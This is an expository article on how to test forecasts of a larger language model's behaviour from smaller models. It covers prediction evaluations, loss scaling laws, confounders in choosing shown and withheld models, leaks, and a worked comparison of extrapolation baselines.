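# Testing forecasts of AI generalisation on larger models than the forecaster has seen

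## What it means to test a forecast on a larger model

Developers of large language models usually train small models before a large one, and use the small models' results to forecast how the large one will behave. To test such a forecast, someone who has seen only the small models makes it in advance, and it is then compared with the large model's results. Suppose, as is common, that a developer has trained several small models and is about to train a larger one. The small models used 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer carries out during training), and they correctly answered 40, 45 and 50 questions respectively on a 100-question benchmark. Before running the next model, which will use 10^23 FLOP, the developer must forecast its accuracy, the share of questions it will answer correctly.

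A model's training compute, measured in FLOP, is approximately six times its number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) times the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in its training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule and estimates that a model of 10 billion parameters makes the best use of its compute with about 205 billion tokens, which comes to 1.23 × 10^22 FLOP. The developer's largest model so far is roughly that size. If parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, as the same paper recommends, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies each by about 3.2. Neither model is near the frontier. The European Union's threshold for models that pose systemic risks is 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of the larger model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice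 Advances AI Safety* (2025).

Scale normally means training compute, and the scale gap is the withheld model's compute divided by that of the largest model the forecaster has seen. In the developer's case it is ten. The comparison is easiest to interpret within a model family, a set of models of different sizes that share their training data, architecture and recipe. One example is the publicly released Pythia family, which *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses for its experiments. If the larger model were also trained on new data, nobody could tell whether a forecast failed because of the change in scale or the change in data.

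### Chan's prediction evaluations

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposed a general form for tests of this kind, called prediction evaluations. Ordinary model evaluations look for a capability, such as giving useful instructions for building a weapon, or a tendency, such as gender bias. Evaluators can try only some of the conditions that a model will meet, and users then find prompts that no evaluator tried, as they did with GPT-4 soon after its release. Evaluation results are therefore useful for a decision about deployment only to the extent that someone understands how they generalise to other conditions. Prediction evaluations are meant to measure that understanding. Chan argues that a developer who cannot predict the results of one more set of tests probably cannot predict what the model will do in the world either.

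An administrator chooses two sets of model evaluations. The forecaster (a developer, an outside expert, a statistical method or an AI system) receives the results of the first set, the initial evaluations, and must predict those of the second, the test evaluations. The administrator limits what the forecaster can know and do. The administrator may only outline the test evaluations, or describe some and withhold the rest, and may also restrict the forecaster's time, computing power and access to the model. Someone then runs the test evaluations, and a judge grades the prediction against the results. Chan wants the limits to be tight enough that an accurate forecaster needs some insight into how the model generalises, but loose enough that a forecaster can still make accurate predictions about a well-understood model.

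His example is a licensing regime in which developers need a regulator's approval before they release certain high-risk models. The developer submits a model with its evaluations. The regulator builds a wider set of tests in the same category of task, puts the developer in a monitored environment where it cannot run the model on them, and describes the tests in detail. The developer then predicts whether the model will succeed at each test. If only about half the predictions are right, the regulator has evidence that the developer does not understand how the model's behaviour generalises, and could ask for more evaluations, demand closer monitoring after release or block the release.

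Chance is a weak standard. If a model fails nine in ten questions on a test, a developer who always predicts failure is right 90 per cent of the time without understanding the model. Chan also suggests a stricter standard, under which the forecaster must beat a reference group, such as people who know only basic facts about the model, like its size and training compute. He would let the judge examine the reasoning behind a prediction too, partly because developers have a reason to overestimate a model's capabilities if the regulator punishes underestimates more heavily.

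Chan leaves open how the administrator should choose the initial and test evaluations. His suggestions all concern the conditions under which the model works. The test evaluations could contain more varied inputs, give the model tools it lacked before, such as web search, or change how the environment responds to its actions. They could even use different tasks. For example, the initial evaluations could concern help with one set of chemical weapons and the test evaluations another. He is also undecided between realistic, high-stakes cases and simple artificial ones, which may give clearer insight into generalisation but little information about any actual deployment.

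### Scale as the difference between the two sets

All of these suggestions keep the model the same. One could extend Chan's scheme to vary scale instead, taking the initial evaluations from smaller models and the test evaluations from a larger one, but no published study appears to have done this from end to end. This would also change what the test measures. Success would show that the forecaster has some grasp of how behaviour changes with scale, but it would take a further argument to conclude that the forecaster can also predict how the large model will respond to unfamiliar users.

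Still, the extension has a practical advantage when the larger model does not exist yet. Chan's regulator has to keep the developer away from an existing model, but nobody can run the test early on a model that has not been trained, so the monitored room is unnecessary. By contrast, *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a forecaster to predict a reasoning model's behaviour on individual inputs, such as how consistent its answer will be across repeated runs. The correct answers for training come from querying that same model, which can be done as often as needed. A developer cannot do this with a model that has not been trained. This also makes one of Chan's own doubts much weaker. He asks whether a developer who is unsure how results generalise should simply run more evaluations and skip the predictions, but the developer cannot evaluate the larger model before it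 is trained.

Developers also make forecasts of this kind already. Hoffmann and colleagues note that developers can typically train a very large model only once, so they must choose its size and training settings from smaller runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls the use of small experiments to predict large models "ubiquitous" in language model development. It gives the example of developers evaluating small models to find a good mixture of training data, then training the large model on that mixture. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) argues that having some idea of a model's capabilities before training can also improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss and part of its performance on a programming benchmark from much smaller runs, though it conceded that some capabilities remained hard to predict. It also announced a plan to register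 predictions before future large training runs.

The nearest precedent for forecasting a single behaviour seems to be work on memorisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of models, describes work that forecasts, before a model is fully trained, whether it will memorise a particular sequence from its training text. These forecasts use either smaller models that have finished training or early stages of the target model's own training run. The developer with the 10^23 FLOP model could not use those early stages, because they have to commit to a forecast before the run. Even then, a correct forecast might show little understanding. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Evan Hubinger (2023) objected to prediction tests generally because a forecaster could train a similar model and watch what it does.

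### What the loss law predicts

The quantity that researchers can forecast best across scales is the loss. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, over many such points, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with the formula

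L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters stand for constants that the researchers estimate from the runs. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still incur, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from a model of limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Both shrink as N and D grow, each by a constant factor per doubling, while E stays where it is.

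Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the law's original constants fitted them badly, because the fitting program had stopped too early and the original paper had rounded the results. Their own estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these values and 20 training tokens per parameter, the law gives a loss of about 2.14 for the developer's 10^22 FLOP model. Of this, 1.82 is irreducible, and limited size and limited data each add about 0.16. At 10^23 FLOP, these two additions fall to between 0.10 and 0.11 each, and the loss falls to about 2.03. The geometric mean probability that the model assigns to the correct next token therefore rises from 11.8 to 13.1 per cent.

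The original constants, even before rounding, give 2.12 and 1.99 for the same two models. The original and corrected predictions for the larger model differ by 0.04, which is more than a third of the whole improvement that the corrected law predicts. The formula may also need revision, because it adds the effects of model size and data, while *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports evidence that the two interact. That paper checked its fits against a withheld model of 1.7 billion parameters. These disputes concern the second decimal place, however, and few behaviours can be forecast nearly as exactly.

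The law is much less informative about behaviour. It predicts only the average loss over all kinds of text, with no separate term for arithmetic, following instructions or refusing harmful requests. A fall of 0.11 could come from slightly better prediction everywhere or from a large gain on a small share of tokens, and the developer's benchmark might depend on either. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute budget as Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters and far less training text. Chinchilla predicted text better on every part of a large, varied collection. Its average accuracy on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark of 57 subjects, was 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0, but it did worse than Gopher in four subjects. The two models' unprompted text was about equally toxic (mean scores of 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081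 for Gopher), and the researchers concluded that toxicity in unprompted text is largely independent of the loss.

A forecaster who knew the loss exactly would therefore still have to forecast the behaviour separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the general point that sudden transitions can make extrapolation fail for individual capabilities even where the aggregate loss is predictable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, lists emergent abilities (which appear in larger models without warning from smaller ones) and inverse scaling (performance that worsens with size) among the phenomena at the limits of scaling laws.

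### A line through the scores, or a reason for them

For the developer with scores of 40, 45 and 50, the obvious forecast is that the score rises 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the next model will score 55. This is a trend baseline, a forecast made by fitting a curve to the smaller models' scores and extending it, without explaining why the scores change. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares two ways to predict the error of a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, on the next larger model in a family. A scaling law fitted to at least three smaller models came within 0.02 of the true error in 72 per cent of cases. A straight line through the two largest of those models did so in 54 per cent. The scaling law forecasts better, but it is still a trend baseline because it does not explain why the error changes with size.

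Now suppose the developer looks at which questions the models got right. Each question gives several worked examples and then an instruction. In half of the questions, continuing the pattern of the examples gives the answer that the instruction calls for, and in the other half it gives a wrong one. All the correct answers are in the first half, where the models got 40, then 45, then all 50 right. This suggests another forecast, that the model copies the pattern in the prompt until it can follow the instruction. Such a forecast is a mechanistic hypothesis, a claim about what a model computes or learns that implies how its behaviour will change with scale. In a footnote, Chan lists both approaches, scaling laws and explanations, as techniques that developers might use to make their predictions.

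If the hypothesis is right, copying cannot sustain the steady gain of 5 points, because it cannot get any more questions right. A 10^23 FLOP model that still copies will score 50, and one that reliably follows the instruction will score close to 100. To predict which will happen, the forecaster also needs evidence about when models become able to follow the instruction. Giving the smaller models the same instructions without the worked examples might provide that evidence.

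A score of exactly 55 would match the forecast read off the line, but it would not refute the mechanism, since a model that had begun to follow the instruction in five of the conflicting questions would score the same. Separate scores for the two halves would be more informative, although another forecaster with no idea of copying could still arrive at 50 by fitting a trend to each half and extending 0, 0 and 0 to another 0. The result would clearly distinguish the forecasts only if the larger model started to follow the instruction on a large share of the conflicting questions. Even then, the forecaster with the mechanism would deserve credit only for having said before the run that this would happen by 10^23 FLOP.

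## Choosing which models the forecaster sees and which are withheld

The developer's four models increase in both parameters and training tokens, so their order by size is clear. Many other sets of models have no single order, and which model an administrator withholds as the larger depends on the measure used. For example, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens uses two-thirds more compute than one with 4 billion parameters trained on 150 billion tokens (6 × 10^21 FLOP against 3.6 × 10^21). The corrected loss law nonetheless predicts a lower loss for the 4-billion-parameter model, 2.21 against 2.26.

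Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that LLaMA-13B can beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less compute. They attribute this to more training tokens and better data filtering.

### Models with the same loss

Du and colleagues propose ordering models by loss. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model partway through training) about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted scores against loss, the three models fell on the same curve for each benchmark. They then trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and models with the same loss again had similar scores. Published results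 for the LLaMA models mostly fit this pattern, but the 65-billion-parameter model did worse early in its training than smaller models with the same loss.

All of Du and colleagues' own models shared one body of text, one tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) and one architecture. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated which of these conditions matter. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, they related a model's loss on general text, L_x, to its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, L_y:

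L_y = K(L_x − E_x)^k + E_y

E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on a given body of text can reach on each, and K and k are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one feature of training at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. The tokeniser and architecture had small effects, and model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost none.

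In their paired comparisons, a model with the Mamba architecture trained on a version of The Pile, a text collection, had an average loss of 3.41 on five sets of general text. A Mamba model of the same size trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, had 3.63. The Pile model had the lower loss mainly because it predicts The Pile's own text so well. On benchmark answers it was much worse, with an average loss of 4.70 against 3.88. Replacing Mamba with Llama, a very different architecture, while keeping The Pile as training data changed the 4.70 only to 4.68.

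These results are for loss, but a forecaster usually has to predict accuracy or some other behaviour. One of the Mamba models never beat chance on a set of science questions, although its loss on the answers followed the curve. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds a single curve for accuracy across model scales and several ways of stretching a limited supply of data, but it averages accuracy over five benchmarks, which could hide differences on any one of them. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models of the same family, size and number of tokens per parameter that differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Some had similar losses but performed differently on later tasks, and some with a lower loss performed worse. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found no effect of weight decay, but they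 tried only two values and measured only loss.

If models with the same loss usually have the same ability, a withheld model must have a lower loss than every model shown. Otherwise the forecaster is only interpolating within the range already seen, even if the withheld model has far more parameters. But loss alone is an awkward way to define the split, because a developer chooses parameters and tokens before a run and learns the loss afterwards. It is simplest to define the split by training compute, keep the number of tokens per parameter fixed, and record every model's loss. Ranking the models by parameters, tokens, compute or loss should then give the same order.

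The administrator could also ask for two forecasts of the behaviour, one before the run and another after revealing the withheld model's loss but none of its task scores. If only the first forecast fails, the forecaster probably misjudged the loss. If both fail, the forecaster misjudged how the behaviour depends on loss. If a mechanistic hypothesis implies that size affects behaviour independently of loss, the administrator could test it by training two models of different sizes on the same data to the same loss and checking whether they differ as the hypothesis implies. Du and colleagues' results suggest that the two models would not differ on ordinary benchmarks.

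### Data, tokenisers and post-training

A split tests forecasts about scale only if the seen and withheld models differ in little besides scale. The most serious confounder is training data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture on very different data and found that models with equal compute scored differently on tasks such as HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that even removing duplicate documents from The Pile shifted the curve slightly. The withheld model should therefore train on the same data as the smaller ones, in the same proportions and with the same filtering.

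Models with different tokenisers are hard to compare mainly because their losses per token are in different units. A tokeniser with longer tokens cuts the same text into fewer pieces, each harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes or characters mostly fixes this. Du and colleagues suggest comparing models on the same public text with a correction of this kind.

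Post-training, which turns a raw language model into a usable product, can change the relation between compute and behaviour. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text, as for post-training. From around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made extra post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods can match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, but says this figure is rough and depends on the benchmark. A withheld model with heavier post-training could therefore beat every forecast because of that training rather than its scale. The administrator can avoid this by testing all the models before post-training, or by giving them all the same post-training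 and stating how its compute grows with the model.

### Tuning the small models

The remaining confounder is a poor choice of hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. This confounder is easy to miss because it can arise even within a uniform family of models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that poor settings can completely hide a scaling law in small models.

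The researchers trained Llama-type models on FineWeb-Edu at seven sizes from 4 million to 268 million parameters, each about double the last. They fitted the loss law to the models from 4 million to 34 million parameters, used those of 67 million and 134 million for validation, and kept the 268-million-parameter models for the final test. They used the validation models to make decisions about method, such as discarding the shortest training runs because this improved the law's predictions for those models. If they had used the largest models to make that choice, the final test would not have been independent.

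The researchers drew random combinations of seven hyperparameters from wide ranges at each size. They tried more than 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest. They then refitted the law as if they had tried fewer configurations, and compared it with the best results from the whole search. No law was visible with 4 configurations per size, and they still could not estimate one reliably with 16. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

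Small models need so much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore find such a configuration about 28 per cent of the time at the smaller size and 73 per cent at the larger. A developer who tries the same small number of configurations at every size will tend to underestimate the smallest models most, so performance will seem to improve with scale faster than it does. This error could distort both trend baselines and mechanistic hypotheses built on those results.

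The law was already recognisable without the other refinements, but they made it more accurate. Choosing the best configuration for each combination of model size and token count cut the squared error on the test models by 50 per cent, and lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut it by 98 per cent.

How parameters are counted made little difference to the fit, but it does change the apparent scale gap. Lourie and colleagues count the parameters that convert the model's output into token probabilities, but leave out the equally numerous ones that convert input tokens into numbers. On this count, the test models are about 8 times the size of the largest models used for fitting. Based on the published dimensions, the ratio would be about 6 with both sets included and about 17 with neither, because each set makes up a large share of a small model's parameters. Compute is a steadier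 measure here, and the gap in compute was about 65-fold because the number of training tokens grew with the parameters.

Lourie and colleagues are much more cautious about extrapolating further. They made several independent estimates of the law, each from 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The estimates agreed near those sizes but diverged at larger ones, because each gave a different value for the irreducible loss. The same problem arose when they compared placing normalisation layers (which keep internal values in a stable range) before or after each block of computation. Placing them before scaled better over the tested sizes. The fitted laws predicted that placing them after would eventually do better if each design had its own irreducible loss, but would never catch up if the two shared a value. The results from the small models were not enough to determine which assumption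 was right.

For a fixed budget, the researchers expect a few well-separated model sizes to be more informative than many close together. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 at 4 million. An administrator therefore has enough compute to tune the shown models thoroughly, and should do so because the forecaster cannot tell a badly tuned model from an incapable one by its score alone. The researchers also limit their method to experiments that keep the data fixed.

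### What the forecaster may see

Once the models are chosen, the administrator must decide what to reveal about the small ones. The most obvious choice is their scores on the test task. The developer's forecaster would see scores of 40, 45 and 50 and could extrapolate to 55. This suits a test of whether an explanation predicts better than the trend alone, because the explanation and the trend baseline use the same evidence.

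Alternatively, the administrator could reveal scores on related tasks only. Suppose the forecaster sees results for questions where the pattern of the worked examples agrees with the instruction (80, 90 and 100 per cent correct), and must predict the larger model's accuracy on questions where they conflict. The forecaster then has no curve to extend for the test task. A forecaster who assumes the same trend holds for both kinds of question will predict nearly 100 per cent. One who suspects that the models are copying the pattern will predict nearly 0, unless they have reason to think the larger model will follow the instruction. To choose between these predictions, the forecaster needs some view of how the two kinds of question are related.

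Withholding the task's own scores makes a purely statistical trend forecast harder to construct but does not rule one out. Someone with scores for hundreds of models and tasks could still learn which tasks' scores tend to rise together without knowing why, and could also use the loss. Withholding the scores also leaves the administrator without the usual baseline. A reasonable substitute would be a rule, stated in advance, for using the trend from the most similar task shown.

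The administrator could also give the forecaster the small models' weights (their parameters) so that they can examine the models' internal computation. A forecaster who suspects copying could look for the parts of the network that do it and disable them to see whether the answers change. But anyone with the weights can also run the models on any question, and so obtain the scores that the administrator meant to withhold. If the aim is to test how much examining the internals adds to knowing the scores on related tasks, the forecaster should give up access to the weights before learning the test task.

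The sizes of the models shown limit what the forecaster can find by examining them. When Lourie and colleagues varied the architecture at random, they gave every model at least two layers, because induction heads, the components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, cannot form in fewer. A one-layer model would therefore not help a forecaster looking for this sort of copying, however well its scores fitted the line. It is not known how much weights or related scores would improve the forecasts' accuracy in practice.

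### Leaks

Showing the forecaster a late checkpoint of the withheld model is the most direct way to leak the answer. *Signal and Noise* reports that accuracy on a set of science questions varied by only 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints of training at 1 billion parameters, so any one of them gives a close estimate of the final score. (Because of this variation, the administrator should grade against an average of the last few checkpoints.) Early checkpoints may be less harmful. If models with equal loss behave alike, a checkpoint whose loss is still above that of the largest model shown should reveal little new. Even so, the early LLaMA-65B results are a reason to exclude early checkpoints.

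It is harder to keep forecasters from using another laboratory's larger model. The developer's withheld model will use 10^23 FLOP, and far larger models are already available to anyone. A forecaster can run one of them on the benchmark or look up its score. Because the models' training data differ, that score is an imperfect guide to how the withheld model will do, but it may well be a better guide than the scores of three small models. An AI forecaster may also have trained on published scores without anybody knowing. *Signal and Noise* alone comes with a public dataset of 900,000 benchmark results. New, unpublished tasks have no published scores to find, but a forecaster could still run the available models on them. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, also ran its entries on private models that entrants could not use. When the withheld model is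 public, the safest remedy is to combine new tasks with the kind of monitored environment Chan describes.

Finally, the forecaster could do what Hubinger warned of and train a similar model. This is easy for models as small as Lourie and colleagues' smallest, which train in under an hour on a single graphics processor. The natural defence is to cap the forecaster's compute, but the cap has to be well below the compute used to train the withheld model. In the example at the start of this section, the 1-billion-parameter model used 6 × 10^21 FLOP to reach a predicted loss of 2.26. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would reach the same loss with less than a third of that compute. If loss is what matters, training this substitute on the same data would reveal most of what the forecaster wanted to know.

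### Open families and closed frontier models

Open model families are the practical place to start, because outsiders can check that the data and training recipe stay the same. *Signal and Noise* uses several. One is a series of models from 190 million to 3.2 billion parameters, built to predict models of 7 and 13 billion, so it already has a scale split. The 7 and 13 billion models belong to OLMo 2, which extends to 32 billion parameters. Another family, DataDecide, has models trained on 25 different bodies of text, at sizes from 60 million to about 1 billion parameters. An administrator could run the same split for each body of text to learn whether a forecaster's success depends on the data. *Signal and Noise* also includes 20 models of 1 billion parameters, ten that differ only in their random starting values and ten that differ only in the order of their data, so a judge can see how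 much a score varies by chance.

Pythia is older and comes in versions trained on The Pile with and without duplicates, and an administrator should not mix the two. The more recent OpenEuroLLM scaling study has already withheld a model, but only to check its scaling law for loss. The larger models in all these families are public, as are many of their scores, so the tasks have to be new.

Outsiders often cannot tell which of two closed frontier models is larger. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades companies on what they disclose about their leading models, found that they disclose least about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, shows that Amazon, Google,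 Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for information about the model, including its size and architecture. The index dates from December 2025, so it does not cover models released in 2026.

Names and release dates are poor substitutes for training compute. OpenAI had historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model. Someone who showed a forecaster GPT-4.5 and withheld GPT-5 as the larger model would probably have the split backwards. Epoch AI stresses that the exact figures are uncertain and that training compute is hard to define. For example, if a large model writes training text for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute that went into the large one.

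A frontier developer knows the sizes, token counts and training recipes of its own models, so it could split them properly into shown and withheld sets. For anyone else to trust the result, the developer would have to give the judge these details, in confidence if necessary, and commit to the split before the large training run begins.

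## Extrapolating the curve: the baseline a forecast must beat

After splitting the models, the administrator needs a baseline to compare the forecast with. An error of 5 points is impressive only if simple extrapolation would have missed by much more, say 15 points rather than 2. Suppose the developer also has a 10^19 FLOP model and gives all four models a new four-option multiple-choice benchmark, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The models score 26, 28, 33 and 41 per cent at 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, and the forecast is for a model at 10^23.

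### From no change to a logistic curve

The simplest baseline is that nothing changes, so the larger model also scores 41 per cent. This baseline is usually weak, but it can be hard to beat on a task where progress has stopped.

A straight line in the logarithm of compute, accuracy = a + b log10 C, uses all four scores. Fitting it by least squares, which minimises the total squared error, gives a rise of 5 points per tenfold increase in compute and a forecast of 44.5 per cent. The line fits the scores poorly, though. At 10^19 FLOP it gives 24.5 per cent, which is below chance. It also lies below the first and last scores and above the two in between, which suggests that accuracy is curving upwards.

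A logistic curve allows for this:

accuracy = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^−(a + b log10 C))

where g is the score from guessing, here 0.25. The curve leaves the floor slowly, rises fastest halfway up and levels off towards 100 per cent. The easiest way to fit it is to express each score as a share of the distance from chance to perfection (41 per cent is 16/75 of the way), convert the shares to log-odds, and put a straight line through the results. This gives 58.5 per cent at 10^23 FLOP, 14 points more than the straight line through the raw scores.

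That forecast depends heavily on the smallest model, because log-odds magnify small differences near the floor. If the 10^19 FLOP model had scored 27 per cent instead of 26, the forecast would have been 52.1 per cent, whereas the straight line's forecast would have moved by only half a point. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the standard error of a 26 per cent score is about 1.4 points, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing a and b to minimise errors in accuracy rather than in log-odds gives the smallest model less influence and produces a forecast of 55.2 per cent.

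In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) deal with noise near the floor by excluding any score less than 5 points above chance. They estimate chance from the average score of ten very small models. In the example, the 5-point cutoff would discard half the data.

The problem is worst when every small model is at the floor. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, fitted a logistic curve to two small Qwen2.5 models that scored near zero on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The curve predicted almost 100 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12. Their remedy is to collect more informative scores. They show the models part of a worked solution, which lifts the small models off the floor, and fit all the results together:

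accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) / (1 + e^−(β1 C + β2 H + β3)))

Here C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the amount of help, and the other six letters are fitted constants. F and L allow for a flat start, and A is the ceiling. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the unaided task. Two such forecasts were made for the same two Qwen2.5 models, using different kinds of hint, and their average was off by 3 points. An administrator could use this as a strong baseline for hard tasks if each question has a correct worked solution.

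### Going through the loss

The two-step method first forecasts the larger model's loss, then converts that loss to an accuracy using a curve fitted to the smaller models. At 20 tokens per parameter, the corrected loss law described earlier gives losses of 2.93, 2.55, 2.31 and 2.14 for the four smaller models and 2.03 for the larger one. A logistic curve from loss to accuracy, again with a floor at 25 per cent, then gives a forecast of 48.1 per cent.

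This forecast is 7 points below the one from the logistic curve in compute, although both are fitted by minimising errors in accuracy. Every tenfold increase in compute is an equal step on the logistic curve in compute, but each one lowers the loss by less than the last: 0.37, 0.25, 0.16 and then 0.11. Replacing the second curve with a straight line from loss to accuracy gives a forecast of 40 per cent, which is lower than the 10^22 FLOP model's score.

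The first step also has to allow for the irreducible loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving it out can easily understate the exponents, which set how quickly loss falls with scale, by more than a factor of two.

Krajewski and colleagues argue for skipping the loss. For models with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, they propose

−log Q = A / C^α

where C is now compute itself, Q is the share of the distance from chance to perfection, and A and α are fitted constants. Like the logistic curve, this is S-shaped, but it approaches perfection more slowly. It gives 49.7 per cent in the example.

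Published comparisons disagree about whether the one-step or the two-step method is better. Krajewski and colleagues fitted both kinds of curve to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested them on larger ones. Their one-step formula had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. They think that errors in the forecast loss grow when the second step converts loss into accuracy. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) instead reported average errors of about 4 points for two-step forecasts and more than 30 for one-step forecasts. The studies used different formulas, and the second study's target models had trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter, so neither ranking necessarily holds elsewhere.

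The table shows each method's forecasts in the example. The 10^22 FLOP model scored 41 per cent, and the middle column gives the score each method would have forecast for it from the three smaller models.

| Baseline | Forecast for 10^22 FLOP from three models (%) | Forecast for 10^23 FLOP from four models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 33.0 | 41.0 |
| Straight line in log compute | 36.0 | 44.5 |
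| Two-step, logistic from loss to accuracy | 39.0 | 48.1 |
| Power law of Krajewski and colleagues | 39.7 | 49.7 |
| Logistic in log compute, fitted to accuracy | 44.3 | 55.2 |
| Logistic in log compute, fitted to log-odds | 44.8 | 58.5 |

Suppose a forecaster predicts 50 per cent and the larger model scores 56, an error of 6 points. The forecaster looks skilled compared with "no change", which misses by 15, or the straight line, which misses by 11.5, but poor compared with the logistic curve fitted to log-odds, which misses by only 2.5. Anyone free to pick the baseline after seeing the result could therefore reach either conclusion.

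### Why the best fit may forecast badly

It is tempting to settle the matter by choosing the curve that fits the small models most closely. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, show why this can go wrong. They trained an image classifier on growing numbers of pictures and fitted its error rate with a power law that levels off at a limit:

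ε = ε∞ + βx^c

Here ε is the error rate, x is the number of training examples seen, ε∞ is the limit, and c is a negative exponent. On runs of up to 500 million examples, curves with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 were almost indistinguishable, because the other two constants could compensate. An exponent of −0.24 fit these runs best, but −0.40 gave the most accurate forecast for runs of 1 to 2 billion examples.

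They therefore judge a method by its error on withheld points at larger scale. They also propose a more flexible formula:

(ε − ε∞) / (ε0 − ε)^α = βx^c

where ε0 is the error rate from guessing. If α is 0, this is the power law above. If α is 1, it is a logistic curve in the logarithm of x. The formula can therefore describe a model that starts near chance, improves rapidly, and settles into a power law only later. It forecast best on more than 70 per cent of their image tasks.

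Alabdulmohsin and colleagues withheld points that are much easier to forecast than the results of a larger model. They generally fitted the lower half of the range of x and forecast the upper half, so the largest x they forecast was only twice the largest they fitted. In most cases x was the amount of training data, and the model's size was fixed. Their argument for judging methods by extrapolation also applies when the withheld points come from larger models, but their success rates may not.

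### Curves with breaks

None of the formulas so far can describe performance that worsens and then improves. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws with smooth bends, or breaks. With one break, the formula is

y = a + b x^(−c0) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c1 f)

where y is the measure of performance, such as the error rate, and x is the scale. If both axes are logarithmic and a is zero, this looks like two nearly straight segments joined by a bend. The first has a slope of −c0. The bend is at d, where the slope changes by c1, and a smaller f makes the bend sharper. The constant a is the limit that performance approaches. For a task that starts at chance, c0 is zero and a + b is the error rate from guessing. Every additional break multiplies in another bracket with three more constants. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws (2026)* proposes a newer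 formula for two scaling variables at once.

Broken curves extrapolated best on 69 per cent of the image tasks and 75 per cent of the language tasks that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had assembled. But in most of these tests the fitted data already included the area around a break, so the results mainly show how well the formula continues a curve after a break the forecaster has seen.

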